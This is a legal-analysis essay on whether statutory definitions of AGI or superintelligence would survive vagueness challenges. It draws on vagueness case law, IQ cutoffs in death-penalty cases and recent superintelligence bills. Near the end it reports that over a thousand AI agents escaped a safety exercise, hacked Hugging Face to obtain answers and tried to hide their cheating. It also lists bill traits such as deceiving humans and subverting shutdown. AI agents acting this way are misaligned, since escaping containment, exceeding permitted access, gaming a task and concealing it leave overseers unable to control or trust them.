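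If this is right, the Court would be much more likely to narrow a vague federal AI law than to strike it down. That would somewhat reassure the law's supporters, but it wouldn't much help a developer who has to decide what to train years before the Court rules. Mannheimer also sees a contradiction in narrowing vague laws. They are supposed to be bad because they let judges and officials make the law, but narrowing them lets judges and officials fill in what the legislature left out.

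### Foreseeability in Europe

European courts ask whether people could foresee the legal consequences of their actions. The European Court of Human Rights set out this test in Sunday Times v. United Kingdom (1979). English courts had stopped the newspaper from publishing an article about thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, because the article might interfere with pending lawsuits. The newspaper argued that the law on contempt of court was too uncertain to justify the ban. The European Court rejected this argument. It held that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their conduct to a reasonable degree, if necessary with advice, but that complete certainty is impossible and pursuing it can make the law too rigid to keep up with events. The newspaper still won, because the court found the ban unnecessary in a democratic society.

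Criminal laws also have to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law. In Cantoni v. France (1996), a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products such as vitamin C under a French law that allowed only pharmacies to sell medicines. He complained that the definition of a medicine was unclear. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that definitions often have grey areas at the edges, but held that this doesn't violate Article 7 if the law is clear enough in the large majority of cases. It also expected people in business to take special care in assessing legal risks, and to get legal advice. American courts sometimes reason similarly. McCarl mentions a ruling that an export regulation was clear enough because it was aimed at a small group of sophisticated international businessmen.

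A good lawyer could have warned the supermarket manager, because France's highest court had already ruled on similar products. Lawyers for the first AI developers to face a new threshold would have no such rulings to consult if asked whether a model was an AGI.

Some laws fail the European test. Estonian courts convicted the acting head of a privatisation agency of causing "significant damage", which they took to include the mere risk of financial loss and a kind of moral harm to the state. In Liivik v. Estonia (2009), the European Court of Human Rights found these criteria too vague for him to have foreseen a conviction.

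The European Union's principle of legal certainty requires rules to be clear and their effects predictable, especially when they impose burdens. In Intertanko (2008), shipping organisations challenged a directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence" without defining the term. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive, reasoning that the term was already familiar in the member states' legal systems and meant an obvious breach of a duty of care. Unlike "negligence", which courts have interpreted for centuries, "artificial general intelligence" has no case law behind it.

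### AI laws in court

AI companies have begun to challenge state laws, but two prominent cases in 2026 produced early orders that left vagueness undecided. Elon Musk's company xAI sued Minnesota in July over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people. On 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, a ruling that doesn't settle whether the law is valid. According to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), the judge found that the public interest strongly favoured the state and doubted that xAI faced urgent harm, since it had waited almost three months after the law passed before suing.

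xAI also challenged Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. In April a judge paused enforcement until the court had ruled on xAI's forthcoming request to block the law, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The state's attorney general had joined xAI and the US Justice Department in asking to suspend the deadlines in the case, so the pause says little about the strength of xAI's arguments.

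Vagueness arguments have done better against laws about other technology. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that restricted minors' access to apps, partly because it was too vague. Fox Rothschild's *Texas federal court enjoins Texas App Store Accountability Act* (2025) quotes passages that include the rule from *Hoffman Estates* that laws affecting speech need a stricter test. In April 2026 another judge blocked parts of an Arkansas law that made social media platforms liable for practices that cause addictive behaviour in minors, whether or not the platforms were at fault. Law360's *Judge Preliminarily Enjoins Enforcement Of Ark. Minors' Social Media Access Law* (2026) reports that the judge thought these provisions were probably void for vagueness. Both laws affected speech. The Arkansas provisions also had no intent requirement to limit their vagueness, a weakness that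 an AI law would share if it punished developers for any capability their models turned out to have, regardless of what the developers knew or intended.

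## Can a statute remove the problem by defining its own terms?

Legislators often give a word a meaning that nobody uses in conversation. The legal definition can then cover things that are poor examples of the ordinary category, or that fall outside it entirely. Under European rules on jam, carrots count as fruit. In 2022, a California appeals court held that the state could protect bumblebees as fish, because the legal definition of fish includes invertebrates.

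The argument against drawing the line is open to a strong objection. Its first premise is about what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence", and legislators don't have to use the ordinary meaning. The US Supreme Court held in Stenberg v. Carhart (2000) that judges must follow a statute's explicit definition even where it differs from everyday usage. If Congress defined superintelligence as a score above 90 on a named test, the fuzziness of the everyday concept would be irrelevant, just as the vagueness of "tall" is irrelevant to a fairground rule that riders must be at least 120 cm.

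The objection is right about what legislators can do. But few legal definitions of AI look like the one in this example, and judges sometimes consider a word's ordinary meaning even when a statute defines it.

### Definitions made of other vague words

The best survey of legal definitions is Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Wayne Law Review. Weitzel collected 100 laws, national strategies and international agreements on AI from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and sorted the words of each definition into themes. Autonomy or decision-making appeared in 54 of them, learning or adapting in 46, and resemblance to humans (usually to human intelligence) in 36. Another 32 documents didn't define AI.

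According to Weitzel, a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would cover a cheap calculator or even a sundial. Some definitions require an "engineered" system, but a sundial meets that requirement because designing one involves applying astronomy. Weitzel also argues that the EU AI Act's definition covers the video game Minecraft and Microsoft Word, since Word uses what you have typed to infer how your sentence will end. An explanatory note to the Act excludes systems that merely calculate formulas, but this doesn't help much if taken literally, because the most advanced AI models also run on basic arithmetic.

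A European judge would probably find a way to exclude Minecraft, but might have to rely on an idea of AI that isn't in the definition.

A very broad definition of AI does little harm if something narrower determines who has to do what. Weitzel therefore goes too far in concluding that regulating AI directly is unlikely to work because nobody can define it. Under the EU AI Act, most of the serious duties depend on how people use a system or how risky it is, so Microsoft Word can count as AI with little effect on Microsoft. Weitzel accepts that the breadth is unlikely to matter much unless a high-risk system is involved. A ban on superintelligence has no such second filter, so its definition alone determines what is banned.

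Copying definitions from earlier laws makes this worse. Adams and colleagues trace most American definitions of AI to a few earlier ones, including one in a 2018 defence law. It covers any artificial system "designed to think or act like a human", as well as systems that fit any of four other descriptions. The Department of Defense needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgets, where an overly broad definition does fairly little harm. Later bills have adopted the same words by reference, sometimes for very different purposes. A definition suited to allocating research money could work badly for deciding whom to fine.

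Definitions that refer to human abilities may also shift over time. Weitzel describes an experiment in which some people read about recent advances in AI and others read about trees. Both groups then rated how essential attributes such as calculating and loving were to being human. Those who had read about AI put more weight on the attributes that AI lacked. If people think about intelligence in the same way, a definition based on "human-like" thinking could become harder to satisfy each time a machine came close.

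OpenAI's definition of AGI has a related problem, because it doesn't specify which year's economically valuable work counts. Weitzel argues that people achieved AGI by this definition in the Victorian era, since by 1901 machines were doing most of the work that had been economically valuable in 1700. This isn't quite fair, because the definition requires a "highly autonomous" system and a steel plough isn't one. But if workers move to new jobs as machines take over their old ones, the choice of year could still decide whether a highly autonomous system qualifies.

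Many governments avoid these difficulties by leaving general-purpose AI undefined. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that regulate AI but host no frontier developer, and found that about three-quarters of their legally binding instruments did not define the term. Definitions were more common in guidance and strategy documents, where mistakes matter least. The EU is the main exception, but its definition requires a model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks "competently", and a developer could dispute whether a model meets either requirement.

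A missing definition matters less when the law regulates conduct. Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions addressed what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A court can punish someone for using AI to make abusive images without deciding how general the model is, but it would have to decide that to apply a capability threshold.

### How the ordinary meaning comes back

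In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it's unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart thought general words have a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones. In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the word alone and has to consider other things, such as the rule's purpose. Legislators can shrink the penumbra by defining "vehicle" as, say, a motorised machine for carrying people. That settles the roller skates, but people can now argue about an electric wheelchair or a child's ride-on car with a small motor.

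Another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to put a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it would be strange to read the rule as forbidding the memorial.

The US Supreme Court faced a problem like Fuller's truck after federal prosecutors charged Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon. Bond had tried to poison her closest friend after discovering that the friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. She stole a toxic chemical from work, bought another on Amazon, and went to the friend's house at least 24 times to spread them on the car door, mailbox and door knob, hoping to cause a rash. The friend could see the chemicals and nearly always avoided them. Her only injury was a minor burn on the thumb, which she rinsed with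 water.

The statute, which Congress passed to carry out an international treaty, defines a chemical weapon as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, unless the purpose is peaceful. Bond's chemicals fit this definition easily. Read literally, it would also make it a federal crime for a parent to consider poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts held for a majority of six that the statute didn't apply to her. He reasoned that no ordinary speaker would call what she used a chemical weapon, although the same substances might count as one if somebody poisoned a city's water supply with them.

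Justice Antonin Scalia agreed that Bond should win, but only because he thought Congress had no constitutional power to punish her. He considered the definition "utterly clear" and quoted the rule from *Stenberg*. If judges could overrule a clear definition because it sounded odd, he argued, there would be little point in writing one. He also argued that the majority had made a merely broad law unintelligible. Detergent under the kitchen sink apparently wasn't a chemical weapon, he said, but the majority left unclear whether it would be one if someone used it to poison a neighbourhood water fountain.

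Scalia was probably right that the definition had made the law clear and that using the ordinary meaning of "weapon" made it vague again. But even he allowed ordinary meaning a smaller role in settling ambiguities within a definition. If a statute defined "breeze" as a kind of draft, for example, readers would know that "draft" meant a current of air, not beer or military service. So the less clear a definition is, the more the ordinary meaning of the defined word matters. A definition of superintelligence that depends on a "broad range" of tasks would give judges on either side of *Bond* a reason to ask what people normally mean by superintelligence.

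The bill that Sanders and Casar announced could run into this. Their summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance, but superintelligence normally means exceeding it. The developer of a system that only matched humans could cite *Bond* and argue that nobody would call it superintelligent. This argument might well fail, because Roberts described the case as unusual and relied heavily on the fact that states normally handle small local assaults. They don't normally handle the training of frontier AI models. The California judges also accepted a legal definition of fish that included bees. The developer would have to guess which approach a court would follow.

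### Applying a definition to a made-up word

If judges fall back on ordinary meaning, they need a way to find it. Many look in a dictionary. Others search a corpus, a large collection of texts, to see how people typically use a word. Tobia (2020), in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, tested both methods on Hart's example.

One group of participants said whether various things were vehicles. A second group read a dictionary definition of "vehicle", mainly "a means of carrying or transporting something". Tobia told them it was the definition of "ailac", a made-up word, so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew about vehicles. A third group saw corpus evidence about "ailac", which consisted of the words that most often appear near "vehicle" in news articles (such as "electric" and "motor") and some example sentences.

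In the first experiment, 206 online participants considered ten items. In another, 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 online participants considered 25 items, including a canoe, a zip line and a decorated war truck (in honour of Fuller). In the largest, 2,835 people considered ten different words, including "weapon", "labor" and "furniture".

Judges, law students and everyone else gave very similar answers. Each group split about evenly over whether a canoe is a vehicle, so legal training didn't help with a borderline case. The method made much more difference. Every judge in the first group said that a bus is a vehicle, but only 68% of the judges with corpus evidence said it was an ailac. About 81% of them rejected airplanes, which most people accept as vehicles. Most of the judges who used the dictionary made the opposite error and accepted a baby carrier worn on the shoulders.

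Tobia suspected that the corpus answers mainly reflected prototypes, so he asked 82 more people to rate how far each of the original ten items was "prototypically" a vehicle and how far it was "technically" one. The corpus answers correlated at 0.93 with the prototypical ratings and 0.72 with the technical ratings. The dictionary answers correlated at 0.58 with the prototypical ratings and 0.95 with the technical ratings.

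To calculate how often each method was wrong, Tobia had to decide how many people must call something a vehicle before it really counts as one in ordinary language. Tobia tried three cut-offs. These were the average error rates for judges:

| Share who must agree | Corpus | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| 75% | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| 90% | 20.5% | 50.8% |

With a stricter cut-off, fewer things count as vehicles, so a broad definition wrongly includes more non-vehicles. Somebody must therefore choose a threshold even in a survey of ordinary meaning, and here that choice determines whether the two methods are about equally bad or one is more than twice as bad as the other.

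Tobia points out that these rates apply to somebody who relies only on the definition or the corpus, while real judges also know the word and the rest of the law. The rates therefore don't show how often real judges go wrong. The lawyers who first proposed the corpus method might also dispute what counts as an error. They had found no recorded use of "vehicle" for airplanes, and on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, they asked whether a possible meaning can be ordinary if nobody is on record using it.

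The dictionary group is the most interesting for stipulated definitions. Much like an official applying a new statutory term, its members had an unfamiliar word, a definition and a list of things to classify. They still disagreed substantially about zip lines, pogo sticks and drones, and so did the judges among them. A careful drafter could improve on that definition, but its terms "carrying" and "transporting" are much easier to apply than "cognitive" and "competently", which appear in definitions of advanced AI.

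Looking up the ordinary meaning would probably help even less with "intelligence" than it did with "vehicle". A dictionary definition of intelligence as the ability to learn and to deal with new situations includes most dogs. A corpus search would return many uses of the word that refer to spying. A judge who set those aside and pictured a typical intelligent being would probably think of a clever person, and might then exclude a system that was brilliant at chemistry but couldn't remember yesterday's conversation.

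### When stipulation works

Stipulation works best when the definition relies on something people can count or look up. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on "very large" online platforms, which Adams and colleagues note it identifies by a threshold of 45 million users a month. Lawyers can still argue about who counts as a user, but they don't have to argue about what "very large" means. The definitions covering carrots and bees can also be checked, since anyone can recognise a carrot and a biologist can confirm that a bee has no backbone.

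The label matters too, at least to judges who think like Roberts. "Weapon" has a strong everyday meaning, and Roberts read the statute in light of it. A drafter can reduce this influence by choosing a term with almost no everyday meaning, such as "covered model" in SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. A developer would struggle to argue that no ordinary speaker would call its system a covered model. The public may also readily accept a statutory definition, since the experiments in *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* support a presumption that words in laws have legal meanings.

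Legislators can also leave part of the definition to an agency. Adams and colleagues warn that this has become harder in the United States since Loper Bright, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a statute uses the word "superintelligence" without further instructions, the agency can no longer expect judges to accept its interpretation. But Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a term within limits, which would let the agency update a list of tests without a new statute.

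A statute can make its trigger clear by defining its own terms, but a clear trigger can still miss the systems that worried its drafters. If the law defines superintelligence as a score above 90 on a named test, a judge who follows the definition would have to rule that a model scoring 89 is not covered, even if its developer advertises it as superintelligent and every expert agrees.

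## What happened when courts drew a line through human intelligence?

Since the U.S. Supreme Court decided Atkins v. Virginia in 2002, a person's life can depend on a measure of intelligence under American law. Daryl Atkins and a friend had abducted and robbed an airman, Eric Nesbitt, and Atkins had shot him eight times. At the sentencing hearing, one psychologist reported that Atkins had an IQ of 59 and a mild intellectual disability. Another thought his intelligence was at least average. The jury sentenced him to death.

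In *Atkins v. Virginia*, the US Supreme Court ruled that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. It reasoned that they are less able to think logically, learn from experience and control their impulses, so they deserve less blame and the threat of execution is less likely to deter them. They are also more likely to confess to crimes they didn't commit. Before the ruling, a jury could weigh a disability alongside other factors as it saw fit. *Atkins* replaced this matter of degree with a category of people who can't be executed.

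But the Court didn't define the category. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026) explains, it left the states to determine who qualifies. Most states followed the clinical definition, which has three parts:

1. Intellectual functioning significantly below average, which clinicians usually measure with an IQ test.
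2. Deficits in adaptive functioning, meaning the skills of everyday life.
3. Onset of both before adulthood.

### Florida's line at 70

IQ scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average of 100. On a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score 70 or less. About 4.8% score 75 or less, so raising the line from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people below it.

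Florida's statute required performance "two or more standard deviations" below average and didn't mention an IQ score of 70. A legislative staff analysis had suggested that the limit could extend to 75. The Florida Supreme Court nevertheless read the statute as a strict cut-off at 70, so a prisoner with no score at or below that number couldn't present other evidence of disability.

Freddie Lee Hall, who was on death row for murdering a pregnant 21-year-old woman in 1978, had a great deal of evidence of intellectual disability besides his IQ scores. His teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, and a former lawyer couldn't understand what he said. His scores on nine IQ evaluations over 40 years ranged from 60 to 80, but the sentencing court excluded the two below 70 for evidentiary reasons. According to *Intellectual Disability, IQ Measurement Error, and the Death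 Penalty*, Hall presented scores of 73, 80 and 71 from three examiners at his hearing, the lowest of which was one point above the cutoff.

### How much does one point mean?

A person who takes an IQ test twice will rarely get exactly the same score. Health, practice, the examiner's manner and lucky guesses all make a difference. Psychologists estimate the typical size of these errors with the standard error of measurement:

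standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.97, which is excellent. Its standard error is 15 × √0.03, or about 2.6 points. For someone who scores 71:

| Confidence | Calculation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 71 ± 2.6 | 68.4 to 73.6 |
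| 95% | 71 ± 5.2 | 65.8 to 76.2 |

With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error would be 4.7 points and the 95% range would run from about 61.5 to 80.5.

The error range estimates where a person's "true" IQ lies, which psychologists define as the average score the person would get over many independent tests. The range reflects measurement noise rather than vagueness, since a perfect test would reveal whether Hall's true IQ was above 70, though it wouldn't show that 70 was the right place for the line.

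### *Hall v. Florida*

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's strict cut-off by five votes to four in *Hall v. Florida* (2014). "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority. He faulted Florida for treating the score as conclusive when clinicians would consider other evidence, and for relying on a scientific test while ignoring the error that its designers acknowledge. He counted at most nine states with a strict cut-off at 70.

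States may still use the number 70, but when a prisoner's score falls within the test's margin of error, he must be able to present further evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits. Hall himself didn't challenge states that draw a strict line at 75 or higher. A line at 75 also separates nearly identical people, but which side they fall on matters much less, because someone who scores 75 gets a fuller hearing that he may well lose.

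Justice Samuel Alito's dissent defended the clear line. He argued that Florida already allowed for error because prisoners could take as many tests as they liked, and several scores above 70 are much stronger evidence than one. He said that assessments of adaptive functioning depend largely on subjective judgments, so relying on them would lead courts to treat similar prisoners differently. He also objected to tying the Constitution to the views of professional associations, because those views change. One association had raised its IQ limit from 70 to a range of 70 to 75 in 1992, then lowered it again in 2002.

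Alito's best argument was about the burden of proof. States can require prisoners to prove that they are more likely than not disabled. If a man scores 74 on a test with a standard error of 2, there is only about a 2.5% chance that his true IQ is 70 or below, yet the majority's rule might still let him present other evidence of disability. Hall's case was closer. His most recent test had a standard error of 2.16, and by the same method a single score of 71 leaves about a 32% chance that his true IQ is 70 or below, though his other scores would reduce that. Still, 32% is a very large risk of error when the result is an execution, and the majority only required Florida to hear the rest of the evidence.

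*Hall* is therefore awkward for both sides of the debate about thresholds. The Court rejected a precise legal line because it was too rigid, but nobody suggested that a law can't draw such a line through a trait that varies by degree.

### *Moore v. Texas* and the wrong prototype

Replacing a number with judgment creates a different danger because judges may rely on a mistaken picture of disability. In 2004, Texas's highest criminal court suggested that most Texans might agree to spare someone like Lennie, the childlike farmhand in John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, from execution. It then gave judges seven questions to consider, including whether the prisoner could make and carry out plans, whether he led or followed others, and whether he could lie effectively.

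Lennie is a prototype in the psychologists' sense. But most people with intellectual disability have a mild form, and many of them can make a plan or tell a lie, so judges who compared prisoners to Lennie were likely to overlook those with mild disability.

The Texas court applied these questions to Bobby Moore, who had killed a shop clerk during a robbery. Clinicians look for performance about two standard deviations below average in any one of three areas: conceptual, social and practical skills. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moore v. Texas* records that Moore was roughly that far below average in all three. The Texas court weighed these weaknesses against strengths such as mowing lawns and playing pool for money. In effect it averaged his abilities, while the clinical rule, like the minimum rule for AGI scores, doesn't let a strength make up for a weakness.

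In 2017 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the seven questions relied on lay perceptions of intellectual disability and created an "unacceptable risk" of executing people with intellectual disabilities. Three justices dissented from other parts of the decision, but they also considered the questions improper, as the Court noted when Moore's case returned in 2019.

The majority also rejected the Texas court's treatment of Moore's IQ. He scored 74, with an error range of 69 to 79. The Texas court had placed his true IQ in the upper part of that range because he was probably depressed during the test and had an obvious reason to do badly. The majority held that such details can't narrow the test's error range. That is statistically debatable, because depression and poor effort can lower a score, but a test is of little use if a court can adjust any result it finds inconvenient.

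*Moore* is a warning against letting officials identify superintelligence by intuition. Their idea of it may come from films, so they might not recognise a system that designs pathogens brilliantly but has no personality and can't hold a conversation.

### Five scores and no formula

Neither *Hall* nor *Moore* settled how courts should treat a prisoner with several IQ scores. An Alabama jury convicted Joseph Clifton Smith of beating a man to death during a robbery in 1997. He had five scores: 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The error range of the lowest, 72, went down to 69.

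The federal trial judge called it a close case and looked at the rest of the evidence. A test put Smith's reading at the level of a 16- or 17-year-old, but he had struggled to keep a bank account and buy groceries. The state's expert concluded from the scores and other records that his intellectual functioning wasn't significantly below average, but Smith's expert disagreed. The judge believed Smith's side and set aside the death sentence.

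In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed to consider how courts should assess the combined effect of several scores. It heard arguments in December 2025 and dismissed the case on 21 May 2026 as "improvidently granted", meaning that the Court should not have taken the case. Smith's victory in the lower courts therefore stands. The Court didn't publish a vote, but The New Republic inferred from the separate opinions that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett had joined the three liberals to make a majority of five.

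Lawyers and judges had proposed several ways to combine the scores. Applied to Smith's, some of them give:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 78 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Median | 74 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.9 | 73.5 |
| Composite, if the tests correlate at 0.8 | 72.3 |
| Bottom of the lowest score's error range | 69 |

A composite treats the five tests as one long test. It comes out lower than the average because fewer people do badly on five tests than on one. When all n tests have the same correlation r with one another, the formula is:

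composite = 100 + (sum of each score's distance from 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

Smith's distances from 100 add up to −127. If the tests correlate at 0.8, his composite is 100 − 127/√21, or 72.3. If each test also has a reliability of 0.97, the composite's 95% range runs from about 69.8 to 74.8, which includes 70. If the correlation is 0.9 instead, the range runs from about 71.1 to 75.9, which excludes 70. So whether Smith's scores alone could defeat his claim might depend on how strongly the tests correlate.

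Alito, dissenting again, wrote that the U.S. Supreme Court had failed to give lower courts workable rules. He would have accepted a composite, a median, or an expert's judgment about where the scores cluster, but not the bottom of the lowest score's error range. Under a lowest-score rule, a man with five scores of 100, five in the 90s, one in the 80s and a single 71 would meet the IQ requirement for intellectual disability. Alito is clearly right to reject that rule, although the appeals court had already disowned it. He also thought higher scores were more trustworthy, because people can score below their ability but not above it.

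Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the dismissal, replied that experts dispute this. She cited a professional association's argument that when all of a person's scores are close to the line, their true IQ may be even lower. The association attributes this to regression to the mean, which usually implies that the true figure behind a single low score is closer to 100, but a composite does behave as the association describes. Sotomayor mainly argued that none of the three experts in Smith's case had combined his scores by any of these methods, so the U.S. Supreme Court had no good record for choosing among them.

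She also doubted that lower courts urgently needed guidance, since Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in twelve years in which courts evaluated multiple scores. That supports the view that courts can work with an imprecise threshold. But the lower courts admitted that the outcome of Smith's case had depended largely on which expert the judge believed, and Alito saw this as a return to the case-by-case judgments that *Atkins* was supposed to replace. Justice Clarence Thomas would overrule *Atkins* entirely.

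A month later the Court declined to hear the appeal of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner. *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case* (Totenberg, 2026) reports that both the state's experts and the defence's had found him ineligible for execution. He is now likely to be executed, whereas Smith was spared even though the experts in his case disagreed. Declining to hear an appeal doesn't mean that the Court endorses the lower court's decision.

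### How far the comparison with AI goes

A law that banned AI systems scoring above 90 on a named test would resemble Florida's in that the trait comes in degrees, the test is noisy, and the consequence is all or nothing. Systems scoring 89 and 91 might be equally capable, and lawmakers would have to choose between relying on the score and letting experts investigate further. *Hall* interprets the ban on cruel punishments, so a developer couldn't simply cite it, but could make the same objection that a strict cutoff treats the score as more precise than it is.

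An IQ of 70 has a definite meaning because test makers have measured large samples of people. AI tests have no comparable reference group, because there is no stable population of models and the average would shift with every major release. Comparing models with a sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues propose, would help. But the reliability in the standard error formula also comes from people's scores, so a test with a reliability of 0.97 for humans could be much less reliable for models.

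Under the clinical definition, judges can also consider evidence other than test scores. Hall's scores were inconclusive, but he also had school records and relatives who remembered his childhood. A newly trained model has no such history.

Errors also have different consequences in death penalty cases than in AI regulation. If a court wrongly finds that a prisoner is disabled, he will usually spend his life in prison, but if it wrongly finds that he isn't, the state executes him. This gives courts a strong reason to hear more evidence in doubtful cases. With AI, missing a dangerous system could be catastrophic, which is a reason to set the line low. But if crossing a low line is a crime, someone could go to prison for building a harmless system.

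## Would a ban on superintelligence be too vague to enforce?

Between September 2025 and September 2026, legislators introduced three bills that define superintelligence, two in the US Congress and one in the British Parliament. Two include prison sentences. None is likely to pass soon. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes the American ban as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The British bill is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that these very rarely become law. But the bills show what happens when legislators try to write superintelligence into a criminal statute.

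### What each bill covers

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar changed the wording of their ban within three weeks. Their 3 September summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A press release from Sanders's office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described systems that "surpass human intelligence" and added ones with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

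The text released on 23 September covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This definition is narrower in that it seems to leave out systems that merely equal people. The argument, based on *Bond v. United States*, that nobody would ordinarily call a human-level system superintelligent therefore no longer applies.

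Britain's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence without comparing AI to human minds. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Under the bill, a superintelligence is an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities that protect the country, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

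Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938, from September 2025, is the oldest of the three. Its definition of superintelligence, as CongressDocket summarises it, includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. The bill would set up a federal testing programme and, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, heavily fine companies that didn't comply.

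| | Sanders and Casar (US) | ControlAI's draft (UK) | S. 2938 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system superintelligent | beating people in most domains or tasks, or being able to disempower humanity | being able to overcome the state's security forces and government | features including long-term autonomy and superhuman cognition |
| What else triggers duties or penalties | any one of six "precursor" traits | improving "precursor skills", or automating AI research | training with more than 10^26 operations |
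| Penalty | up to 20 years in prison | up to life in prison | fines of at least $1 million a day |

### Which humans, and most of what?

"Most" is better than "broad" because it naturally means more than half, but somebody still has to decide what to count. Suppose an official lists six domains, and a system beats people at mathematics, programming and science but not at long-term memory, social judgment or visual reasoning. That is only half the domains, so the system doesn't meet the threshold. If the official splits mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same system beats people in five of eight domains and does meet it.

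Which people the model is compared with matters even more. A leading model from late 2026 would probably beat the average adult at most written tasks, since the average adult can't program or do university mathematics. It would beat the best specialist in each field far less often. Whether today's models are superintelligent under this part of the definition therefore depends on the comparison group, which none of the published descriptions of the bill specifies. OpenAI's president has already said that one of the company's models might be AGI, so a dispute about whether the leading models meet the definition is plausible.

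In *Johnson v. United States*, the US Supreme Court objected to a law that left unclear both how to measure a crime's risk and how much risk was enough. The comparison with humans has both problems, and the possible sentence is severe. A developer would argue that it can't know which tests will count, and that an official who disliked the company could pick the tests on which its models do best. Marcus (2026) had a similar worry about the earlier version. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he called it naive about the complexities of benchmarking and warned that it would leave room for authoritarians "to play games with the rules".

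The government could fairly point out that AI developers are sophisticated businesses, that a finished model has test results, and that the Supreme Court usually saves an unclear federal law by reading it narrowly. The Court could, for example, take "human" to mean the best human experts. The law would then survive, but today's models would probably fall outside this part of it.

These replies work less well for the ban on development, because a company starting a training run has to predict the test results and then guess which ones a court will care about.

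### Six traits that may already exist

A prosecutor might never need to prove that a system is superintelligent. Del Schlangen's Reason article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a clause about any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. A company that used the system only internally would still be deploying it.

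The listed traits include the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the list also covers AI systems' ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions.

Schlangen argues that this would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors' own September announcement said current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which are two of the six traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) also reports that over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating, which looks like both hacking and deception.

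If Schlangen is right, though, the leading developers have a weaker vagueness argument, because the law would clearly cover them, just as the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* clearly covered the shop. The better objection is that a law called a superintelligence ban would also ban much else. Congress may choose to ban existing systems, but it should probably do so knowingly.

Some of the traits are clearer than others. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could reasonably disagree about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. Schlangen thinks "automate" avoids this difficulty because it needs no adverb, but that word also seems open to dispute. A program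 that schedules experiments overnight automates part of the research process, and the quoted words don't specify how much of it a system has to take over.

"Deceive humans" is worse because it covers a program that bluffs at poker, and presumably nobody wants to imprison the owner of such a program. A court might exclude the poker program if it applied the requirement that a trait "could lead to" superintelligence to each system separately. But it could also decide that Congress, by putting deception on the list, had already determined that deception meets this requirement.

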